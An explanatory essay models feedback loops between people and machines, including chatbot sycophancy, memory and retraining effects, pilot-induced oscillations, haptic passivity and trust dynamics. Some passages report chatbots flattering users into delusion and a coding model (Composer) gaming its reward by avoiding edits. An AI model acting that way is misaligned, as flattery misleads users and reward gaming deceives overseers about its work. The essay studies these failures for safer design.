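# Feedback loops between people and AI systems: when mutual adaptation settles, escalates or creates dependence

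## What it means for a loop between a person and a machine to be stable

In a feedback loop between a person and an AI system, each reacts to what the other has just done. Recommender systems, driving aids, prosthetic limbs and chatbots all form such loops with their users. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a potentially endless loop in which users' choices become training data for the system, which then shapes what users prefer. Researchers can use control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, and dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change over time, to study whether a loop brings the person and the system back on course after a disturbance or carries them further away.

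Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he may have found a new mathematical formula, and it replies that the idea looks original. He had half expected to hear that it was nonsense, so he writes back with more confidence. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, which now sounds more confident, so it agrees more warmly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions a ChatGPT user whose conversation went on for 300 hours and left him certain of his formula and certain that he was a superhero. Many other people mention an idea to a chatbot and soon forget it. Two equations are enough to show how the same kind of exchange can end either way.

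### When agreement dies out and when it grows

Let h be the user's conviction: zero when he is undecided, positive when he believes the idea, negative when he rejects it. Let a be the chatbot's agreement, positive when it endorses the idea and negative when it argues against it. Together the two numbers are the state of the system, the set of quantities that the model tracks over time. One turn of conversation changes them like this:

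h(t+1) = 0.6·h(t) + k·a(t)

a(t+1) = 0.6·a(t) + k·h(t)

Each turn, each side keeps 60% of its current conviction and adds k times the other's, so k measures how strongly they influence each other. The numbers are illustrative, and putting a number on conviction at all is a simplification. Engineers simplify pilots in a similar way. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) treat the operator as a system with inputs, outputs and hidden states such as trust and workload. They call these states useful for design but hard to define precisely or measure directly.

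If h and a are both zero, they stay at zero. Such a point is an equilibrium, or fixed point. It is a stable equilibrium if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. (Textbooks often call this asymptotic stability, and keep plain "stable" for the weaker property of staying nearby.)

Whether zero is stable here depends on how the sum h + a and the difference h − a change each turn. Adding the two equations shows that each turn multiplies the sum by 0.6 + k, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference by 0.6 − k. These multipliers are the system's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain combinations of its quantities. The test for stability in a linear system that moves in steps is that every eigenvalue must be smaller than 1 in size (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*).

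At k = 0.3 the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.3, and any disturbance dies out. At k = 0.5 they are 1.1 and 0.1. The difference between user and chatbot still vanishes almost at once, but the component they share grows by 10% a turn, doubling about every seven turns. The table shows what happens when the user starts with a slight belief of 0.1 and the chatbot starts neutral. Its last column includes a ceiling on both quantities, explained below.

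| Turn | Conviction at k = 0.3 | Conviction at k = 0.5 | Conviction at k = 0.5, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.872 | 0.438 |
| 60 | 0.000 | 15.2 | 0.503 |

After one turn, the user's conviction has fallen to the same level in every column. A one-turn test would therefore not distinguish a chatbot that lets the conviction fade from one that later strengthens it.

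The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks over one full trip round the loop. If we hold the user's conviction at 1, the chatbot's agreement settles at k/0.4, which is 0.75 when k is 0.3. If we then hold the chatbot's agreement there, the user's conviction settles at 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The loop gain is therefore about 0.56, and the disturbance shrinks with every trip. At k = 0.5 the gain is about 1.56, so the disturbance grows. The dividing line is a gain of exactly 1, at k = 0.4, where the larger eigenvalue also reaches 1.

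The two influences need not be equal. If the user responds to the chatbot with strength p and the chatbot responds to the user with strength q, the eigenvalues are 0.6 ± √(pq), so stability depends only on the product of p and q. When a very impressionable user (p = 0.8) is paired with a chatbot that hardly adapts to him (q = 0.1), the larger eigenvalue is 0.88 and the loop is stable. Weakening just one side's response can therefore be enough to stabilize the loop.

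In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) present a model whose outcome depends on a similar product. A language model and N − 1 users are all estimating an unknown quantity. The language model learns from the users, trusting each to a degree λ₁, and they trust it to a degree λ₂. Each side treats what it hears from the other as fresh evidence, although part of it is its own opinion returning. If (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above 1, the group settles with growing confidence on a false value. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for the product to exceed 1, provided that trust does not fall as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues think it tends to fall.

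Two-way influence does not by itself make a loop unstable. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a 2026 analysis of chat records, found that users and chatbots influence each other, and it estimated that this influence fades with time. Whether a loop amplifies depends on both the size and the sign of the gain. If the chatbot responds to conviction with doubt, its equation has −k·h in place of +k·h. At k = 0.5, which was strong enough to make the loop diverge when the chatbot agreed, the eigenvalues become a complex pair of size 0.78. The user's belief dips below zero on the third turn, swings back, and settles. The swings grow only if k exceeds 0.8. In richer models, they can also continue indefinitely. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) finds a regime in which human abilities cycle without settling.

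Another proof that disturbances die out at k = 0.3 uses a method that also works for equations nobody can solve. Let V = h² + a², the squared distance from the resting point. V is half of (h + a)² + (h − a)², and one turn multiplies those two squares by 0.81 and 0.09. V therefore falls to at most 0.81 of its value each turn and approaches zero. For the user in the table, it goes from 0.0100 to 0.0045 to 0.0033. A quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive around it and never rising along the system's path is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Dahleh and colleagues use the same sum of squares to prove stability for a pair of nonlinear equations. The proof fails at k = 0.5 because V grows by a factor of 1.21 a turn when user and chatbot agree.

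### What a ceiling does to runaway growth

A conviction of 15.2 means nothing. People run out of certainty to gain and chatbots run out of superlatives, and a linear model has no room for that. The usual repair is to pass the right-hand side of each equation through the function tanh, which leaves small numbers nearly unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1:

h(t+1) = tanh(0.6·h(t) + k·a(t))

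a(t+1) = tanh(0.6·a(t) + k·h(t))

The ceiling changes little at k = 0.3. Tanh never increases a number's magnitude, so V still falls to at most 0.81 of its previous value each turn, from any starting point.

At k = 0.5, zero is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. Two new stable equilibria appear where x = tanh(1.1x), at about +0.5 and −0.5. Near them the eigenvalues are 0.82 and 0.07, whereas the larger eigenvalue at k = 0.3 is 0.9. The user's certainty therefore recovers from a small drop faster than a passing enthusiasm fades at k = 0.3. The growth in the table's last column ends at one of these stable equilibria, so the final state resists correction.

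A system with two stable equilibria is bistable, meaning that where it ends depends on where it starts. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here the boundary between the two basins is the line h + a = 0. A user who starts at 0.2 with a chatbot that starts at −0.1 ends up convinced. If the chatbot starts at −0.3, the same user ends up firmly rejecting the idea, and the chatbot's position also ends up firmly negative.

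The basin also determines how much change it takes to get out. Suppose both sides have settled at +0.5 and a friend talks the user down to zero. The chatbot is still at +0.5, so the sum is still positive, and if the user resumes the conversation, his belief climbs back to where it was. To free him with one talk, the friend would have to bring him slightly below −0.5, so that he disbelieves the formula a little more firmly than he had believed it.

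In this model, small, steady pressure works better than a single large push. Subtracting a constant inside the tanh in the user's equation represents a friend who casts a little doubt on every turn. Up to about 0.04 a turn, the convinced state survives at a slightly lower level. Beyond that, it disappears and the pair drifts into disbelief, so a steady 0.1 works even though a single push of 0.5 does not.

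A change like this in the number or stability of equilibria, as a parameter crosses a threshold, is called a bifurcation. When the convinced state disappears under pressure, it merges with the unstable equilibrium that separated the two basins, and both disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation. Raising k past 0.4 produces a pitchfork bifurcation instead, in which one stable equilibrium becomes unstable and two stable ones branch off on either side. At k = 0.42 they are near +0.24 and −0.24. Just below the threshold, the only warning sign is slow recovery. At k = 0.39 a disturbance takes about 69 turns to halve, and in a short record it would be hard to tell from one that was growing.

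A published model of a user and a flattering chatbot also centres on the pitchfork. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) measures conviction as the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a delusion. The strength of the loop is the product of an echo gain (how much the assistant mirrors him) and a flattery gain (how much he enjoys it). His scepticism sets a threshold for this product. A user with no initial leaning has one resting state below the threshold and two entrenched ones above it. An initial leaning turns the pitchfork into its lopsided saddle-node version. The illustrations come from simulated users, so the paper shows that such a threshold follows from its assumptions, but not where real people fall relative to it.

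Eigenvalues are calculated from straight-line approximations of the true equations around an equilibrium. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to a control textbook, notes that this establishes stability only near the equilibrium. A pair can therefore recover from every small disturbance and still be pushed into another basin of attraction by a large enough one.

### Settled, runaway and trapped

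Three outcomes recur in research on people and adaptive machines. Co-adaptation, in which person and machine both change in response to each other, is stable when those changes settle and small disturbances fade, as they do at k = 0.3. In runaway escalation, a small disturbance grows as it goes round the loop until some limit stops it. A dependence trap is a stable equilibrium at which the person relies heavily on the machine and has low unaided ability or wellbeing.

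Escalation is a process and a trap is a state, so one can lead to the other, but each can also occur alone. The man with the formula may become more and more certain, until he has no doubt left, without losing any skill. Someone else may enter a trap gradually, with no apparent escalation, as each month he does a little less by himself, finds it a little harder when he tries, and delegates a little more.

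The engineering term "stable" can mislead here, because a stable loop isn't necessarily good for the user. In a cockpit or a power station, stability is desirable because designers chose a good equilibrium. Nobody chooses the equilibrium between a user and a chatbot, which is wherever their adjustments to each other happen to cancel. A Lyapunov function can prove that they will return to it, but not that the user is better off there. By the mathematics alone, the convinced state at +0.5 is a success. Judging whether it is good for the user requires a separate measurement from outside the loop, such as whether the formula is correct or how well the person does without the machine.

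Whether AI use traps people in a lasting loss of skill is an open question. Mathematical models can easily produce such a trap. Jolakoski and colleagues use equations in which human reasoning can either decline or improve. They describe irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis because existing studies mostly cover immediate performance and short-term retention.

### Three speeds of adaptation

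The toy model measures time only in conversational turns. Real AI systems adapt to people on at least three timescales, each corresponding to a different part of the equations. Within a conversation, the context changes the chatbot's agreement a. Across sessions, stored memory sets the starting value of a. Across versions of the chatbot, retraining changes k.

During a conversation, a model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, and only the text in its context changes. To measure the effect of that text, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, each in one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries per student. They then asked five language models for personal advice, with and without those histories in the context, and had another model judge whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. Llama 4 Scout's uncritical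 agreement rose 25% with a real user's history, but it also rose 15% with a synthetic conversation that came from no user, so some of the effect is not adaptation to a person. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change. The experiment covers only the user's influence on the chatbot, which is half of the loop, and suggests that this influence varies a good deal between models.

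Memory affects the loop over days and months. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process began to compile memories from past chats without users asking, and a 2026 version also revises them as time passes. Users can read a summary and correct it. In the toy model, memory removes one way out of the loop. If a friend has talked a user down to zero, a new chat without memory starts with the chatbot at zero too, so there is nothing to amplify, but a chatbot with memory may start where the old chat stopped.

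Evidence that memory increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, has grown since May 2025, when OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that memory sometimes made the problem worse but reported no evidence of a broad effect. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a condensed memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, more than the raw conversations did. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. *PersistBench* (2026) removed the memories from five models on 200 test items, and sycophancy fell substantially in all five, to an average failure rate of about 30%. That rate may be too high because the model that graded the answers could still see the memories. These comparisons each capture a single moment,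 so they don't show how a loop develops over time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) calls for studies that follow the same users through many interactions and record how both the users and the AI change.

Retraining is usually the slowest of the three, and it differs from the others because the system adapts to its users collectively, so one person's feedback alters the model that everyone gets. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, even validating doubts and fuelling anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI concluded that the new signals had together weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Small trials before the launch had looked good because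 the people in them liked the model. An earlier company statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The table's first row of results shows the same problem, since after one turn a chatbot with k = 0.5 looks no worse than one with k = 0.3.

In the toy model, an update of this kind changes k for every user at once, so it can push a population past the bifurcation overnight. Rolling k back to 0.3 undoes the damage, because zero becomes the only equilibrium again and everyone drifts back to it. Real convictions may not reverse so easily, particularly if people's friendships, money or reputation have come to depend on them.

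Slow retraining at least gives people time to notice a problem between versions, but that interval is shrinking. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its model, Composer, on the responses of working programmers and can release a new version about every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the code edits that the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it did not write could not count against it. Nothing in the reward reversed that incentive, and the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if the developers had not seen the decline on their monitoring charts and rewritten the reward.

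## People inside control loops, from aircraft to robots (1940s to 2000s)

The toy model of a user and a chatbot left out reaction time, because nothing happens between turns. But an aircraft keeps moving while a gunner notices his error and pushes the handle, so each correction responds to a situation that has already changed. During the Second World War the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who later named the field of cybernetics, tried to predict the paths of aircraft under fire and came to treat the pilot as a feedback mechanism. In Britain the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin tested people steering a power-driven gun. He hoped that a gunner's movements would depend on his error in a roughly linear way, so that the existing theory of automatic servomechanisms would apply to gunners too. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, trace later pilot models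 to Tustin's tests.

### Pilot and aircraft as one system

Before the war, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan judged it almost impossible to treat controlled flight mathematically, because a pilot who had found the best way to handle one aircraft would switch to a different way, perhaps without noticing, when flying the next. McRuer and Krendel later based their model on this adaptability.

In one set of experiments, an instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only the error between a randomly moving target and a machine's output. He tried to cancel the error with a stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger, while the experimenters varied how the machine responded.

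| What the stick controls | How the operator responds to the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Adds it up over time | 0.18 s |
| Speed | In proportion to it | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | In proportion to how fast it is changing | 0.43 s |

The evidence is modest, because the first row comes from a different person, a relatively untrained non-pilot, and the experimenters estimated the delays by sliding one trace over another until they matched. Even so, although the operator behaves differently in each row, the combined output of operator and machine always moves at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier. Anticipating the machine lengthens the delay, as the last row shows.

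McRuer and Krendel write the combination as

pilot × aircraft ≈ ω·e^(−τs)/s

Dividing by s means adding up over time, e^(−τs) means a delay of τ seconds, and ω measures how hard the pair corrects. This is the crossover model. Its name comes from ω, the crossover frequency: the pair corrects errors much slower than ω almost completely and has little effect on much faster ones. If the target holds still, the error x obeys

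dx/dt = −ω·x(t − τ)

Any error would fade if there were no delay, but the delay makes the pilot keep pushing for a moment after the error has gone, and overshoot.

To find the stability limit, suppose the error swings at a constant size, x = cos(Ωt). The left side of the equation is then −Ω·sin(Ωt) and the right side is −ω·cos(Ωt − Ωτ). The two match if Ω = ω and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, Ωτ = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine. The limit is therefore ωτ = π/2, or about 1.57. All swings die out below that value and grow above it. Loop gain gives the same limit, because a swing that returns in step with itself is 2ωτ/π times its original size, and this ratio is 1 at the limit.

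If a pilot corrects at ω = 3 radians per second with a delay of τ = 0.3 seconds, the loop's phase margin is 90 degrees minus ωτ, or about 38 degrees. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take before an oscillation sustains itself. The table shows the effect of a further 0.25-second delay from the aircraft.

| | Pilot alone | With 0.25 s of machine delay | Same machine, gentler pilot (ω = 2) |
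|---|---|---|---|
| ωτ | 0.90 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Phase margin | 38° | −5° | 27° |
| Loop gain | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Size of each swing relative to the last | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.32 |

The pair stays stable with up to about 0.22 seconds of extra delay. At 0.25 seconds, just over that limit, the swings grow slowly, doubling about every 11 seconds. The pilot in the middle column is doing exactly what worked in the first column. He can restore stability by correcting less strongly, just as weakening one side's response was enough to stabilize the user and the chatbot, but pilots under stress tend to correct more strongly.

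### When a skilled pilot and a sound aircraft run away together

Pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is the traditional name for an oscillation that a pilot sustains by trying to stop it. Pilots have experienced PIOs since the Wright brothers, mostly as a brief wobble while getting used to a new aircraft. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), written by an expert committee at NASA's request, describes a severe one that instruments recorded aboard a T-38 jet trainer in 1960. The automatic stabilizer had started a small oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the stabilizer off and took over. Within about a cycle, the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and the swings grew to 8 g, close to its design limits. They ended when he stopped trying to control them.

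This was runaway escalation between a competent person and a machine that would normally have flown steadily on its own. Letting go of the controls is the usual remedy, but a pilot close to the ground may not be able to.

The crossover model explains why delay is dangerous, but not how an aircraft can fly well and become uncontrollable a second later. Much of the explanation is that the actuators, which move the control surfaces, have a top speed. While the pilot makes small movements, the surface follows the stick with hardly any lag. If he moves the stick a little further at the same rhythm, the surface can no longer keep up, and it is still travelling one way when he has begun to move the stick the other way. At full saturation it can lag by almost a quarter of a cycle. This extra delay depends on the size of his movements, so the same loop can recover from a small disturbance but diverge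 after a larger one, which means that normal flight has a limited basin of attraction, in the terms used earlier.

In older hydraulic controls, the stick stiffened when the actuator reached its limit, which gave the pilot some warning. Fly-by-wire aircraft, which carry the pilot's commands as electrical signals, may give no such warning.

The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed in this way on 25 April 1992. According to the National Research Council, the pilot raised the landing gear while climbing away from a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base. This automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. With the engine's steerable nozzles on, which the test rules forbade at low altitude, the new response was much stronger than the designers had intended for low, slow flight. At about 40 feet the nose began to pitch up and down, and the aircraft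 hit the runway after four or five oscillations. The pilot got out safely, and investigators found no malfunction.

The recording fits the account of rate limits. The tail surfaces could move at up to 60 degrees per second and the oscillation had a frequency of 0.67 hertz, so they could travel about 22 degrees in a quarter of a cycle. They reached roughly 20 degrees each way, in the triangular pattern of a surface moving at top speed almost all the time. A quarter-cycle lag at that frequency is 0.37 seconds, well above the 0.22 seconds that the pilot in the worked example could tolerate.

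The jump in sensitivity was dangerous by itself. The committee gives 1.5 as a typical gain margin for a pilot doing precise tracking, so a 50% increase in gain from either the pilot or the aircraft is enough to sustain an oscillation. Many fly-by-wire systems respond gently to small stick movements and more strongly to large ones. If the response becomes three times as steep beyond some point, a pilot who has been moving the stick right up to that point has to move it only a third further to raise the average gain by 50%.

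Sweden lost two JAS 39 Gripen fighters to related faults. According to *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft by the aviation museum Aeroseum, the first prototype began to swing violently from side to side while landing from its sixth flight on 2 February 1989, and crashed. The second aircraft, a production Gripen, crashed on 8 August 1993 while the same test pilot was flying it in a display over central Stockholm. He had 4,364 hours of military flying and had displayed the Gripen about 50 times.

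*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from the Swedish accident investigation board (SHK), reconstructs the last seconds of the flight. During a slow left turn, an automatic trim function had switched itself off, as designed, so the pilot was holding the stick about two degrees to the right to keep the turn steady. He then levelled the wings with almost the same stick movement as in practice. Because of the two-degree offset, the stick briefly reached its limit and the aircraft rolled much faster than he expected. As he corrected, the control surfaces reached their top speed and the aircraft's responses lagged increasingly behind. Within about 2.5 seconds, the pitching was too large for the control system to stop. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

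Saab's engineers, whose analysis the National Research Council quotes, estimated that the delay between stick and pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. In the crossover model, a pilot whose own delay is 0.3 seconds would then have to keep ω below 1.4, less than half the value in the worked example.

SHK attributed the crash to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot issue commands faster than the surfaces could carry them out. Every Gripen had this flaw. The pilot had exceeded the height and angle-of-attack limits set for the display, but SHK named control-system deficiencies as the cause of both crashes. Saab's engineers had known that the aircraft could pitch up beyond recovery, but they considered the margin sufficient because they thought no pilot would steer in a way that used it up. SHK found this judgement reasonable for the time, but thought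 it should have been analysed more deeply, given what was already known about rate limits and PIO.

In its investigation of the 1993 crash, SHK describes pitch oscillations that grew until the aircraft was out of control, whereas the National Research Council's committee calls the event "ultimately non-oscillatory". The linear model predicts only the growing oscillations, but once the actuators saturate, an aircraft may depart from controlled flight in one direction without completing another cycle.

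### What the investigators concluded

The National Research Council committee believed that most of the severe events blamed on pilot error began with designs that misled the pilot. It therefore replaced "pilot-induced oscillation" with "pilot-involved oscillation", which keeps the abbreviation PIO without blaming the pilot. Analysts could often find, after the fact, a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot could seldom have worked it out in time. The committee found rate limiting in most of the severe PIOs for which recordings exist. Speakers at a NATO workshop, reported in AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), noted rate limiting in every catastrophic case and concluded that a PIO should count as a failure of the design process.

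Rate limiting might start these events or only worsen them once they are under way. The committee thought that researchers had neglected the first possibility and that nobody yet understood the process well.

Gradual testing is a poor way to find such faults. The committee describes a trial of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter, which cut the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. To see whether refuelling was safe, the crew approached a tanker in stages, and the F-14 handled well to within about five feet of the fuel basket. On contact it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Data from a later test showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last seconds, when he switched from keeping formation with the tanker to aiming at the basket, which required accuracy in inches. The good handling at each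 earlier stage had depended on his corrections being small.

The National Research Council committee also warned that test pilots adapt very quickly to a new aircraft and may compensate for its defects without noticing. It recommended that they look for trouble deliberately, including with manoeuvres that designers dismiss as unrealistic. It could not offer a reliable test to replace such searches, because it found no validated criteria for PIOs involving rate limits or other strongly nonlinear effects. It identified sudden changes in the aircraft as the weakest point of existing pilot models, because too few experiments covered them. The crossover model therefore has its best support when an attentive, practised person controls a machine whose behaviour stays constant, but the worst accidents happen under other conditions.

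### Energy as a guarantee for any user

Designers of robots that share a handle with a person wanted a guarantee of stability that didn't require measuring each user's delay and gain. They got one by making the robots passive, meaning that a robot never gives out more energy than was put in or stored.

Take a handle of mass m, held by a spring of stiffness k and slowed by friction b. Its stored energy is V = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed and x its displacement. If a hand applies a force F, then

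dV/dt = F·v − b·v²

The stored energy cannot rise faster than the hand supplies power, F·v. If the hand is passive too, the same limit applies to its own stored energy. Hand and handle move at the same speed and push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the power one receives is the power the other gives. These terms cancel when the two limits are added, so the total stored energy can never rise. This makes it a Lyapunov function for the whole system, and friction drains it until the motion stops. The argument works for nonlinear parts and doesn't require an equation for the hand.

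It does need the hand to be passive, which is far from obvious because muscles burn fuel and reflexes act with a delay. In *Neural, Mechanical, and Geometric Factors Subserving Arm Posture in Humans* (1985), Mussa-Ivaldi, Hogan and Bizzi had a robot arm nudge the hands of people holding its handle. They measured how strongly each hand resisted before the person could react deliberately. The hands behaved much like springs, so a machine moving them around a closed path could extract almost no net energy. Hogan argued in *Controlling Impedance at the Man/Machine Interface* (1989) that the arm appears passive from the handle, despite its active muscles and reflexes.

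Communication delay can make a system lose passivity even if both ends are passive. Suppose an operator steers a distant robot arm through thick syrup. The link sends the hand's velocity to the robot and the syrup's resistance back, and each trip takes a quarter of a second. If the hand moves back and forth once a second, the resistance returns half a cycle late. By then the hand has reversed, so the force that should oppose it pushes it along. The link therefore supplies energy at both ends, to the syrup through the arm and to the operator through the handle.

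Anderson and Spong solved this problem in *Bilateral Control of Teleoperators with Time Delay* (1989) by making the link imitate an electrical transmission line without losses. In effect, each end sends a mixture of force and velocity. For any positive constant n,

F·v = [(F + n·v)² − (F − n·v)²] / 4n

The first square is the power travelling out, and the second is the power coming back. A constant delay then only stores energy in transit, so a link built this way stays passive however long that delay is.

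A similar problem arises when a computer makes a handle feel as if it were touching a wall. The computer reads the handle's position every T seconds and holds the force constant in between, so the force is on average T/2 out of date. For a virtual spring of stiffness K, this adds a force of KT/2 times the speed, in the direction of motion. In *Passivity of a Class of Sampled-Data Systems* (1997), Colgate and Schenkel derived the physical friction b that the device needs to absorb it:

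b > KT/2 + |B|

B is the friction that the software simulates. It helps when the device moves slowly, but near the fastest motion the computer can register, the speed estimate lags so much that the simulated friction pushes the wrong way. With K = 1,000 newtons per metre, B = 0.2 newton-seconds per metre and a reading every millisecond, the device's own friction, b, must exceed 0.7 newton-seconds per metre, so a device with b = 1 would pass. With a reading only every ten milliseconds, the requirement would rise to 5.2 and the same device would fail, although a user might still hold it steady. Because the condition guarantees safety with every passive user, devices that fail it can still work with most of them.

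### When the person supplies the energy

Hogan measured people who held on while a machine disturbed them. Someone performing a task can behave differently. Suppose they push back towards a target with 50 newtons for each metre of error, but 0.2 seconds late. For slow movements, a delayed spring acts like an undelayed spring plus negative friction, here of 50 × 0.2 = 10 newton-seconds per metre. That is ten times the friction of the device in the last example. Friction in the person's arm may offset some or all of it, but the physics doesn't guarantee this.

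In *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?* (2013), Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli tested the assumption that operators are passive. They found that operators could behave passively or actively, depending on the task. The passivity proofs remain correct, but operators do not always meet their conditions.

Engineers had already begun to measure energy continuously instead of relying on assumptions about it. In *Time-Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Interfaces* (2002), Hannaford and Ryu introduced a passivity observer, a program that multiplies force by velocity at every time step and keeps a running total. If the total shows that the machine has given out more energy than it received, a second program adds just enough friction to absorb the excess. Their test device stayed stable with simulated walls stiffer than 100,000 newtons per metre, and with delays of 15 milliseconds.

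This removes the need to design the machine for the worst case, but it limits only the machine's behavior. If the person can also add energy, the machine needs extra friction. For example, if the person acts at worst like negative friction of 10, the machine must provide more than 10 of ordinary friction, which makes it heavy to use. The conflict is harder to resolve in a rehabilitation robot, which must itself supply energy to lift a weak arm.

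Conversation has no known equivalent of this kind of energy accounting. At a handle, an instrument can measure force and velocity, whose product is power, and whatever energy one side gives the other receives. A user who passes his confidence on to a chatbot has no less of it afterwards, and a chatbot can praise him without using anything up, so nothing cancels when we add the two sides together. The sum of squares V = h² + a² proved stability for the toy model only because we had written equations for both the user and the chatbot. The robot designers needed no equation for the person, so their guarantee covered every passive user. A stability proof for conversation has to start from how particular people respond, and it holds only while they keep responding that way.

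## Trust in automation as a changing quantity (1992 to 2025)

In a process plant or an airliner on autopilot, the automation runs the controls while a person watches and decides when to take over. Operators often have to make this decision without fully understanding the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides the decision in such cases. By trust they meant an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is part of a feedback loop in which the machine's performance changes the operator's trust, and that trust changes how much the operator uses the machine.

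### Faults in a simulated plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changed in such a loop, using a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each by hand or on automatic, for 60 trials over three days. After each trial they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Pump faults appeared on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

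Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, reproduce. Slightly rearranged, it is

Trust(t) = φ₁·Trust(t−1) + A₁·[Performance(t) + φ₂·Performance(t−1)] + A₂·[Fault(t) + φ₃·Fault(t−1)] + a(t)

The equation predicts trust from the previous trust rating, the plant's performance on the current and previous trials, and any faults on those trials. The final term, a(t), is random error. The coefficient φ₁ measures inertia. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, set it at 0.5, a value that had fitted the 1992 data well. At that value, half of a disturbance to trust remains on the next trial and an eighth remains after three trials.

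The ratings may follow performance partly because of how the instructions were worded. Participants had to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording encouraged them to treat trust as a score for the plant.

Trust alone also doesn't determine whether operators use automation, because a skilled operator may prefer to do the job by hand. In later experiments with the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) added self-confidence, meaning operators' confidence in their own control, as a factor. Trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers.

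Gao and Lee report that trust did not fully recover when the pump became reliable again. The 1992 equation does not easily explain this, because if φ₁ is below 1, trust should recover completely once the plant has worked normally for long enough.

### Where trust settles

A simpler equation shows what ought to happen:

T(t+1) = T(t) + g·(E − T(t))

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, E is the latest experience (1 if the machine worked, 0 if it failed), and g is the gain, the fraction of the gap between T and E that one experience closes. If E stays constant, each trial multiplies the gap by 1 − g. The gap shrinks toward zero for any gain between 0 and 2, and trust overshoots only if the gain exceeds 1.

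People seem to react more strongly to failures than to successes, so the model should have a separate gain for each. The table shows trust for an operator who starts at 0.80 and sees one failure, on trial 3. The gain for success is 0.1 in both columns.

| Trial | Machine | Trust, failure gain 0.1 | Trust, failure gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | has worked twice | 0.84 | 0.84 |
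| 3 | fails | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 4 | works | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 7 | has worked four times since | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 12 | has worked nine times since | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With equal gains, four successes make up for the failure. With the larger failure gain it takes nine.

Unequal gains also change where trust ends up. If the machine works with probability r, the average change per trial is r·g₊·(1 − T) − (1 − r)·g₋·T, where g₊ is the gain for success and g₋ the gain for failure. This is zero at

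T* = r·g₊ / [r·g₊ + (1 − r)·g₋]

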